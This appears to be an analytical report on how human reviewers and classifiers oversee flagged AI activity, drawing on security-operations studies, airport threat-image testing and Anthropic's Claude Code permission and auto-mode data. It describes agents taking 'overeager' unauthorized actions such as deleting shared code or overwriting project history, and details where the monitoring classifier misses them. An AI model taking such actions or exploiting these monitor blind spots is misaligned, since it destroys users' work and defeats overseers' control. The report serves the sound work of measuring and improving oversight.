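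The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right, or 83%, but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60. In one case, a special firewall rule for software developers had set off the alarm. Eleven of the 12 analysts correctly called the alarm false, but only one could explain why. Some of the others confirmed that the activity had just felt normal.

Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed everything unread would have scored 67%, which makes the 83% less impressive. On the two real threats, the analysts gave 19 correct answers out of 24. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. One of the three weakest participants finished in 18 minutes, was highly confident, and hadn't looked at the detailed fields in the alerts.

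Moosmann and colleagues concede that some analysts may have understood a case but explained it badly because they had little practice writing explanations. Participants also had only five minutes per case, which most said was tight. But several explanations merely repeated the alert's name, and in one the analyst wrote that there was no problem because the system had prevented the action.

A correct decision without a reason still causes problems. The analysts were right about the developers because the activity felt normal, but an attacker who makes malicious activity look routine will benefit from the same feeling. Engineers also can't correct a faulty rule unless someone tells them why it fired. When an AI company bans a user, whoever hears the appeal needs to know what the first reviewer saw.

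Participants had trouble finding information in time. They often blamed missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the SOC's database of machines. The clearest case was a scheduled security scan, which the database identified by name. All 12 analysts judged it correctly, and eight explained it.

Language models are good at collecting scattered facts and summarising them. The SOC didn't use them at the time of the test in April 2025, and the researchers barred them from the exercise. Five of the 12 analysts said they used AI but felt unsafe doing so, and the other seven said they didn't use it. An assistant that summarised a machine's owner, purpose and recent history in one paragraph would probably save a lot of time. It could also give a fluent reason for a wrong decision, and an analyst who struggles to explain a case would find it hard to notice the error.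 Flawed ChatGPT advice misled the doctors in Pakistan even though they had more than twice as long per case. A trial of AI-assisted triage therefore needs some cases in which the summary is wrong, because measuring only the time saved would miss the wrong decisions that such summaries cause.

### The Cry Wolf experiment

Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, varied the number of false alarms to see how this affected people's decisions, which none of the studies above did. The study used a simulated alarm system called Cry Wolf. All the alarms concerned "impossible travel", in which someone logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. A thief may have the password, or the user may have a phone that still connects through its home country. Participants saw details of the logins and had a playbook of typical travel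 times and other advice. They had to escalate or dismiss 50 alarms, with no time limit.

Roden analysed results from 51 people, mostly students with little knowledge of security. Half the alarms were false in one group, and 48 of the 50 were false in the other.

| Average result | 50% false | 96% false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated | 84% | 98% |
| False alarms dismissed | 68% | 74% |
| Escalated alarms that were true | 75% | 17% |
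| Time for all 50 alarms | 13.95 minutes | 19.25 minutes |

On these figures, people who saw more false alarms caught more of the true alarms, which is the opposite of what the low-prevalence effect would predict. Roden, who had worked as a security analyst, suggested that people surrounded by normal activity learn what it looks like and notice anything unusual.

The evidence for this is thin. Each person in the 96% group saw only two true alarms, and Roden had designed one of them to be obvious. Each person in the other group saw 25, including harder ones. The 96% group's lower precision, 17% compared with 75%, doesn't show worse judgement either. If the other group had judged the 96% group's alarms with the same success rates it had on its own, its precision would have been only about 10%, because so few of those alarms were true.

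The difference in time is also uncertain. Roden accidentally put an entire class of 20 students into the 50% group. Volunteers from outside the two classes took longer, nearly 24 minutes on average, and most of them were in the 96% group.

Later accounts of the experiment differ from the thesis. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes 51 people in groups of the same sizes, but gives the higher false alarm rate as 86% (43 false alarms and seven true ones) and calls the assignment random. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) also uses 86%. Roden and Layman may have reclassified five alarms after the thesis. In the 2023 analysis, the group with more false alarms was still slower and less precise, but did not differ significantly from the other group in the share of true alarms it caught.

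So the experiment gives no good evidence that false alarms made people miss attacks or made them more alert. It lasted about 15 minutes, and alert fatigue may take weeks to develop. Participants could also examine the evidence behind each alarm, and in the chemical plant study, being able to do so almost removed the cry-wolf effect.

The number of false alarms that participants escalated should worry a safety team. Escalating had no downside for them, and one said they had escalated doubtful cases so that no threat would go unnoticed. If the reviewers of Filter B escalated 26% of its false flags, as the 96% group did, the second stage would receive about 1,300 harmless exchanges a day and at most 85 harmful ones. At four hours each, the harmless exchanges alone would occupy about 870 people.

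### Surveys by companies that sell security tools

Articles about SOCs often cite the percentage of alerts that analysts ignore or of analysts who feel overwhelmed. Many such figures come from surveys by companies that sell products to reduce alerts, and the origin is easily lost. The conference slides of Yang and colleagues report a survey of 2,303 IT security and SOC analysts, in which 51% felt that alerts overwhelmed their team and 55% weren't entirely confident that they could prioritise and respond to them. The slides credit the market research firm Forrester, but the numbers match a survey that Trend Micro, a security software company, publicised in May 2021. Trend Micro described the respondents as decision-makers.

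The survey may accurately reflect how respondents felt, but it doesn't measure how many alerts they ignored or how many attacks got through as a result. The company behind it also sells a remedy, which gave it a reason to ask about the complaint. Logs like those from Illinois are much better evidence for a staffing plan, even though they come from only one centre.

### How far the comparison with AI safety review holds

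SOC analysts and AI safety reviewers both look for rare harm among many harmless cases, and both face opponents who adapt. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that malware changes so quickly that rule writers make detection rules broad to cover every variant. These rules then flag innocent activity, as does Anthropic's retrained cybersecurity filter for Fable 5.

Both kinds of team also adjust their detectors according to what reviewers find. In security, *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research attributing much of the unnecessary work to unspecific rules. It also repeats the criticism that machine-learning tools for sorting alerts are "end of pipe" solutions, because they deal with excess alerts after the rules have produced them. However, *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions added to suppress false positives accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.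 An old exception can hide a new attack, so someone has to review the exceptions as well as the alerts.

Exceptions are riskier still for an AI company. A SOC can exclude a single scanning machine after confirming that it belongs on the client's network. If an AI company sets its filter to ignore violent threats in fiction, anyone can claim to be writing a novel. The company could limit exceptions to customers whose identity and work it has checked, but it doesn't know who most users of a public chatbot are.

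Reviewers of chatbot conversations also have less access to the facts than SOC analysts do. An analyst in a company's own SOC can often ask a colleague whether a login was theirs. A safety reviewer usually has only the account and its conversations, and every further look intrudes on someone's privacy. SOC analysts face limits too. Some can't see a client's network plans because they are classified, and others receive alarms about encrypted traffic they can't read. Poor visibility of devices and networks was the most common complaint in the interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, raised by 71% of analysts and 60% of managers.

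The two fields differ more in how they define harm. The owner of a network can decide what is allowed on it, so an alarm about old Java is benign if the owner accepts the risk. Nobody has that authority over a conversation about suicide or a violent fantasy. The user, the company, the police and the public may disagree about whether it was harmful, and the company's standard can change, as OpenAI's did after Tumbler Ridge.

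It is also harder to find out later whether a safety reviewer was right than whether a SOC analyst was. After a break-in, investigators can examine the affected machines, although in Illinois this took weeks and the cause of nearly a quarter of the alerts stayed unknown. Even careful researchers can have trouble with labels. Moosmann and colleagues classify an alarm about a routine Windows connection check as false in their main results but true in a footnote. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method that avoids this problem by injecting synthetic attacks into a working SOC, so that the experimenters know the right answer. A safety team can plant an invented conversation too, but if a reviewer dismisses a real conversation, the company may never learn what the user did next.

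The comparison works best for AI agents that a company runs on its own systems, such as OpenAI's internal coding agents, because the company sets the rules, records each action, and can question the employee who instructed the agent. It works worst for conversations with the public, where figures such as Illinois's one true alert in 10,000 or the 83% accuracy of Moosmann's analysts are a poor guide to what to expect.

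## Testing whether reviewers are rubber-stamping

The obvious way to check whether people still review a machine's requests is to count how often they refuse. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of these prompts, and suggests that many users are "clicking through reflexively".

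Reviewers may be rubber-stamping, but the approval rate can't show whether they are. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A careful reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% at random also approves 97%, but lets through about 29 of the 30 dangerous requests.

The rate also changes when the agent or its users change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put it at 93% in March, five months earlier. Users may have become less attentive since then. But the agent may also have made fewer bad requests, or the people who rejected most prompts may have switched to the new auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead.

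Anthropic's best evidence on rubber-stamping from ordinary use is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users are clearly willing to say no, but plans and commands don't deserve rejection equally often. A user may reject a safe plan because it is too elaborate, while a command that follows from an agreed plan is usually what the user wanted. The difference in rejection rates therefore fits with careless clicking, but it would also appear if users read everything. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they recommend that tools distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach.

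Approval rates also leave out the prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Some of these users supervise by interrupting the agent instead. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

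Asking people directly gives a clearer picture of their habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. The figure was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. A manager therefore can't assume that someone who checks code carefully, or knows the risks, also reads permission prompts closely.

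But the survey can't show how many dangerous actions got through. To find that out, someone has to give reviewers a case with a known right answer and record what they do.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran such a test through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but didn't know on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier.

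The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had backed up the classifier, the two together would have blocked 943 commands, raising detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, presumably because both missed some commands that looked harmless.

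Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's users reject 3% of prompts in general. If testers rejected safe prompts at about that rate, then after 50 or more prompts they were hardly more likely to reject a dangerous command than a safe one. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe prompts the testers rejected, so this comparison is rough.

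With this many testers, the 13.6% figure is accurate to about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the main result. It is much less clear how far the result applies to other reviewers.

Detection was already very low at the start, when testers had seen few prompts, so fatigue within the session can explain only part of the failure. The prompts may be another cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. This explanation is weaker for commands that were clearly dangerous, unless the danger was clearer to Anthropic than to the testers.

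The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects and a destructive command in a temporary test environment would destroy nothing anyone needed. Some may have read the command and approved it for that reason. Developers with their own files at stake might do better. But people who know that someone is evaluating them usually take more care.

The decline from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say that the vendor chose at random when to show the command, or that it controlled how many prompts each tester saw first. Testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Research on false alarms makes a real decline plausible, but this comparison doesn't establish its size.

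The classifier's 89% also needs careful interpretation, because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic reports no false positive rate for the experiment. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used, so the result may rest on a small set of examples. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that 62.7% of another set of dangerous tasks still ended in harm with Claude Code's classifier switched on.

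Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and says that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

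The nearest independent experiment gave a much higher figure for human review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required.

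Yan's participants had an easier job. They read plain-language descriptions, did no coding at the same time, and finished after 18 decisions. They also had good reason to stay alert, because they should have blocked more than a third of the actions. Even so, 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport, which nobody had asked it to do.

The two experiments suggest that the 13.6% figure applies to one kind of prompt in one kind of work and is not a general limit on human attention. They still give companies good reason to doubt that permission prompts protect anyone during a long coding session, and companies that rely on these prompts should run their own tests.

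### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity Anthropic tested.

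These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally dangerous. Suppose that 63 of every 100,000 sessions contain serious unrequested harm in each mode. If the pipeline flags those 63 sessions and 937 others in manual mode, the share is 6.3%. If it flags the 63 harmful sessions and 2,562 others in auto mode, the share falls to 2.4% only because there are more false flags.

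Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic advises them to review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems. People who follow this advice do their riskiest work in manual mode, so mistakes there are more likely to count as serious. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar users to the two modes and count harm in all their sessions.

### Planting cases with known answers

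Airports have a well-established way of testing reviewers on the job, called threat image projection. Software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of between 1% and 4% of real passengers' bags. When the security officer sees something suspicious and presses a button, the system immediately reveals whether the threat was projected. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. The software records the officer's hit rate, the share of projected threats the officer detects.

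Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed similar suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. EU rules now attach consequences to the results. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), officers at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

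A safety team can plant cases in the same way. It takes a closed case whose answer it knows, changes the identifying details and places the case unannounced in the queue. After the reviewer decides, the system must record the decision and stop, so that no ban or police report follows. The team should tell reviewers that it plants cases, but not which ones. The airport officers also knew that they were being tested this way.

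The seeds should include harmless cases as well as harmful ones. A reviewer who upholds every flag without reading it will catch 100% of the harmful seeds, so the problem shows up only in the harmless ones. With both kinds, a team can calculate its reviewers' sensitivity and criterion, or more simply, subtract the rate at which they uphold harmless seeds from the rate for harmful ones. If reviewers uphold 60% of harmful seeds and 58% of harmless ones, their decisions barely depend on whether a case is harmful.

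Matched pairs test for rubber-stamping more directly. The team could plant the pharmacy student's question about a lethal dose twice, once after the exam revision and once after messages about a relative the user hates. A reviewer who reads only the highlighted question will treat both cases alike. If an AI model recommends decisions to the reviewers, some seeds should also include a wrong recommendation, to test whether they overrule it.

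Somebody has to decide the right answers for the test, and an ordinary reviewer's old decision isn't good enough because it may have been a rubber stamp too. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) ranks the people who could do it, from best to worst: the experts who write the policy, the highly trained specialists who label the company's reference cases, experienced lead reviewers, and the main reviewing workforce. When the policy experts disagree about a case, the team should leave it out of the test.

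The scoring should also cover whether reviewers chose the right action. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), lists "wrong selection" as a separate error, in which a reviewer is right to act but takes the wrong action. For example, a reviewer might ban a user when the case called for an urgent referral to the police, which would count as a success in a simple hit rate.

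The best evidence that planted cases measure how well reviewers detect real ones comes from a large European airport. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers whose hit rate on projected threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

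But officers caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones. Scores on seeded cases are therefore better for comparing reviewers or tracking a team over time than for estimating how much real harm the team catches.

Buser and colleagues don't think projected threats can replace covert tests, partly because the projections cover only the X-ray screen and not the rest of the checkpoint. A case planted in an AI safety review queue likewise tests only the reviewers, because it bypasses the filter. To measure end-to-end detection, a company also needs testers who open ordinary accounts, attempt something harmful and see whether anyone stops them.

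### How many seeded cases a team needs

A detection rate from a small number of seeds is imprecise. If reviewers detect a share *p* of *n* harmful seeds, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If reviewers catch 80% of 100 seeds, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or about 8 percentage points, so the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%.

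| Harmful seeds | Margin of error at 80% detection |
|---|---|
| 25 | 16 points |
| 100 | 8 points |
| 400 | 4 points |
| 1,600 | 2 points |

A margin of eight points is often too wide to settle the question a company cares about. In the example of the broad and narrow filters, the broad one caught more harm only if reviewers recognised at least 82% of the harmful cases. A measured rate of 80% from 100 seeds can't show whether the team's true rate is above or below 82%. A margin of three points would take about 680 seeds.

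Comparing two periods is even harder. If a team uses 100 seeds before a change and 100 after, the difference between the two results has a margin of error of about 11 points, so a fall from 80% to 70% could be chance. The team would need about 290 seeds in each period to have an 80% probability of detecting a fall that size.

The team that handles Filter B's 5,085 flags a day could plant 150 seeds a day, half of them harmful. The 50 reviewers together would judge 100 harmful seeds in less than a day and a half, so managers could follow the team's performance closely. Each reviewer would see only three harmful seeds every two days and would need more than three months to reach 100, so managers would learn about individuals slowly.

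Managers who judge individuals too early will punish some reviewers for bad luck. Suppose all 50 reviewers truly detect 80% of harmful cases, and a manager retrains anyone who scores below 70% on 20 seeds. About four of them (9%) will score below 70% by chance.

Buser and colleagues approached this problem by measuring reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. A value of 0.7 is usually enough for a first impression or for comparing groups, but decisions about individuals should rest on at least 0.8. The officers' scores needed an average of 125 projected threats in six months to reach 0.7, and 214 to reach 0.8.

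Those numbers rose as the officers improved. In the last half-year, reaching 0.8 took 324 projected threats, and 82% of officers hadn't seen that many. Nearly everyone was scoring close to the maximum, so the test could no longer separate good officers from very good ones. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

### Performance by hour and queue length

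A single detection rate can hide periods when reviewers catch fewer seeds. For each seed, the team should record the time of day, the length of the queue and how many cases the reviewer has judged since their last break. It can then check whether detection falls as workload rises.

Airport researchers have analysed projected threats in this way. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which officers' hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, and then fell faster. EU rules let officers screen X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how officers' performance changes over time.

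The software should insert each seed at a random time, so that every reviewer sees seeds both early and late in a shift. The team can then compare each reviewer's early results with their own late results, which avoids the main weakness in Anthropic's figures for long sessions. With 75 harmful seeds a day, Filter B's team would collect 1,500 in 20 working days, or 250 for each hour of the six-hour shift. The margin of error for each hour would be about five percentage points.

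Queue length is harder to study because days with long queues differ in other ways. A news event may double the number of flags and also bring in a new kind of case that reviewers find difficult. The cleanest solution is for the company to randomly assign reviewers 60, 120 or 180 cases a day, with the same mix of seeds. It could then measure how much detection falls as the load rises and use the result in its staffing plan.

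### Second reviews, timing and appeals

Seeds only test reviewers on cases that the team thought to plant. A second reviewer can find errors in real cases by judging a sample without seeing the first decision. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) describes how a company can check whether seeing earlier verdicts affected the quality of its past reviews, as well as standard tests for whether error rates differ between teams.

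When harm is rare, high agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that they are reading the cases. If two reviewers each uphold 2% of flags at random, they agree on about 96% of cases without reading any. Auditors can correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Kappa would be about zero for these two reviewers.

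The sample also has to be large, especially for dismissed cases. Suppose Filter B's reviewers dismiss about 5,000 flags a day and wrongly dismiss eight or nine harmful ones. A daily random sample of 100 dismissals will contain one of those mistakes only about one day in six. Seeds measure missed harm with much less reviewer work. Second reviews are more useful for upheld flags, which are fewer, and for dismissed flags with high scores.

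Decision times can reveal the worst rubber-stamping with little extra work. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and no one can read a long conversation in that time. The team should look at the whole distribution of times, because an average of 79 seconds could mean that reviewers spend five seconds on half the cases and 153 on the rest. The minimum plausible time also depends on the material. Yan's participants took only about eight seconds per action, but each action was a short description.

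A long decision time doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the case properly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tracked the gaze, heart activity, clicks and confidence of 36 people completing programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. Participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but they often missed the hidden ones while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the hidden defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

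Reversals on appeal are outside evidence that reviewers wrongly upheld flags. They are most informative when the person hearing the appeal decides before seeing the first reviewer's reasons. But the reversal rate depends heavily on who appeals. The rise in Anthropic's rate from about 3% to 11% could mean that its bans became less accurate, or that more innocent users learned how to appeal. Appeals also never reveal harmful cases that reviewers dismissed, because those users have no reason to complain.

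### How testing can go wrong

Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeds. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 airport officers rated 600 projected images, and 34% of the images showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation. Some threats seemed to pass through solid objects, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were in implausible places, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto bags.

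Flaws like these can raise scores without improving safety. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 officers searched the same images in a simulated task. They missed a threat about 6.5 percentage points less often when it lay at an odd angle to the things around it. Only about one image in six had this flaw, so the effect on the airport's overall results was small. Without the flaw, the miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%.

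Invented conversations could be much easier to spot. A seeded account might have no history, or the user might state a plan for violence more plainly than real people do. Reusing real closed cases avoids some of these clues but raises privacy questions. A team can test its seeds by mixing them with real cases and asking reviewers to pick out the seeds. If the reviewers do better than chance, the seeds need more work.

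Teams also need to replace seeds regularly, because reviewers talk to each other and remember striking cases. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers' hit rate rose because of greater skill or familiarity with the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library that represents the threats officers are supposed to find. If a safety team's seeds all concern violence, the team won't learn how well its reviewers recognise content about biological weapons.

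Testing reviewers adds to their workload. Filter B's 150 daily seeds would take seven and a half hours to review, slightly more than one person's working day. A team of 50 can absorb that, but a team of 43 can't, because it is already at 98.5% of capacity. The added work is also a larger share of a small team's time. *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes a medical audio project that hides three recordings with known answers in every batch of 30, so 10% of the work is testing.

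Adding 75 harmful seeds to Filter B's 85 real cases also raises the share of harmful material in the queue from 1.7% to 3.1%, and almost half of that material is fake. This may help reviewers, because people find more targets when targets are less rare, but the team's score then applies only while the seeding continues. Immediate feedback could also mislead reviewers, just as airport officers who learn that a bag contains no projected threat may wrongly assume that it contains no threat at all.

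A low score doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping. They may have read each case carefully but judged it badly, or the case file may have lacked the facts they needed. To check whether workload is the cause, the team can give the same kinds of seeds to similar reviewers who have unlimited time. If detection rises from 60% to 85%, workload is causing reviewers to miss seeds, and the company needs fewer flags or more reviewers. If it stays at 60%, more time won't help, and reviewers need better information, clearer rules or more training.

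## Reducing the load without losing recall

A company with overloaded reviewers can send them fewer cases in several ways. The order matters because each step applies only to the cases left by the one before. The early steps lose little recall if the team is careful, but the later ones ration reviewers' time and leave some harmful cases unread.

### Removing cases that need no review

Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, but exempts most actions from the classifier's check. Without this check, the agent can use tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It can also edit files inside the user's project, because version control lets the user inspect the edits later. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

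These exemptions are fairly safe because they depend on what an action can do rather than how suspicious it looks. Broader exemptions are dangerous because they can allow almost anything. For example, many people who approve actions by hand write a rule that lets the agent run any Python script. Auto mode suspends such rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend is bound to be incomplete. A mistaken exemption is also hard to discover because exempt actions never produce a flag that someone could check later.

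Few chatbot conversations are inherently harmless in this way. The best cases to remove from the main queue are requests that the model has already refused, which some monitors flag more often than the requests it answers. If 40% of Filter B's flags were for refused requests, removing them would cut the load from 5,085 cases a day to about 3,050. But someone whose request is refused may try again, so the team should still count refusals in the account's history.

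### Merging duplicates

Several flags often share one cause. At the computing centre in Illinois, a single incident produced nearly all the alerts that researchers linked to real attacks. A reviewer who reviews such flags one at a time repeats the same work and may never see the pattern.

Anthropic merges flags from self-assessment, a system in which Claude rates the safety of its own conversations. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), software groups the day's flags by organisation every night, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team.

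A team can also condense the text that reviewers read. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a method for monitoring AI agents that operate a computer. A model summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries, so that a reviewer can start from an overview. The researchers call this early research with room to improve.

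Merging flags delays review, since a flag raised in the morning waits until night. A rule that looks for repeated flags misses a person who reveals a violent plan only once, so the most severe flags need to go straight to a reviewer. If one of a business's 5,000 employees is planning a crime, a summary of the whole account may describe only the harmless majority.

### Adding a second stage

In a cascade, a first stage that uses little compute passes only what it flags to a more careful second stage. The first stage can flag generously because a false flag uses some computing time but doesn't yet take up a reviewer's time.

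Auto mode's classifier is a two-stage cascade. The first stage reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and gives a yes-or-no verdict. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage rereads the same material and reasons before deciding.

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for both stages, which it had tested on 10,000 actions from its employees' everyday work, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 52 real "overeager" actions. An overeager action is a dangerous, unauthorized step that an agent takes to finish its task, such as deleting shared copies of code when asked to tidy up.

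| | Harmless actions flagged, out of 10,000 | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 850 (8.5%) | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 40 (0.4%) | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears 810 of the 850 false flags, or 95%. It also clears about 11% of the correct flags for overeager actions, which reduces recall from 93.4% to 83%.

A second stage of this kind can never reduce misses, because it doesn't check the actions that the first stage allowed. It can only clear flags, and some of the flags it clears will be correct. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user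 had approved one similar action earlier.

The second stage probably clears many false flags in the same way, by finding that the user did ask for the action. If so, making it stricter about consent would bring many of those false flags back. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The 17% miss rate is nine missed actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of actions, and Anthropic doesn't explain why, but it implies three or four misses. The second stage therefore lost five or six correct flags, and with another 52 cases it could easily have lost two or nine.

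Both miss rates may also be too low. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had discovered it later, so they exclude actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same cases to tune the first stage, which tends to make a classifier look better than it will be on new cases. The artificial leaks give more precise figures, but they are a different kind of danger, and real overeager actions are harder to spot because they look like ordinary problem-solving.

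Few of the 40 remaining false flags interrupt anyone. When auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the session ends instead.

If a company sent the flags to human reviewers, using both stages would mean they saw 11% fewer of the harmful cases but had far fewer flags to read. The system would catch more overall if the shorter queue raised the share they caught of the harmful cases they saw by more than an eighth, for instance from 70% to 80%. The testers in Anthropic's later experiment had much more room to improve than that, because they approved most of the dangerous commands.

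A cascade also does better than raising the threshold. In the illustrative service, Filter A produces about 50,000 false flags a day and 95 correct ones. A second stage with auto mode's error rates would leave about 2,350 false flags and 84 correct ones. Filter B, which has a higher threshold, finds 85 harmful exchanges but leaves about 5,000 false flags. The cascade would therefore find almost as much harm with 21 reviewers as Filter B finds with 42. Error rates for coding agents may not apply to chatbot conversations, so a company would have to measure its own.

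### A cascade with almost no first-stage cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade that refuses requests without involving a reviewer. It protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that scores internal activity while the model writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange.

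In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. That is about 550 second checks and five refusals per 10,000 exchanges.

The cost of a two-stage cascade for each exchange is

cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *e* is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. In an earlier version, the first stage was a classifier about a third as expensive as the second, and it escalated about 10% of exchanges. That version cost 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of running the second stage on everything. The probe costs almost nothing, because the model has already computed the activity that it reads. The newer version therefore costs about 5.5%, which agrees with the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

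Auto mode's second stage can completely overrule the first. The weapons cascade instead combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%, so a high probe score still affects the final decision. Combining the scores helps because the probe's and classifier's errors overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

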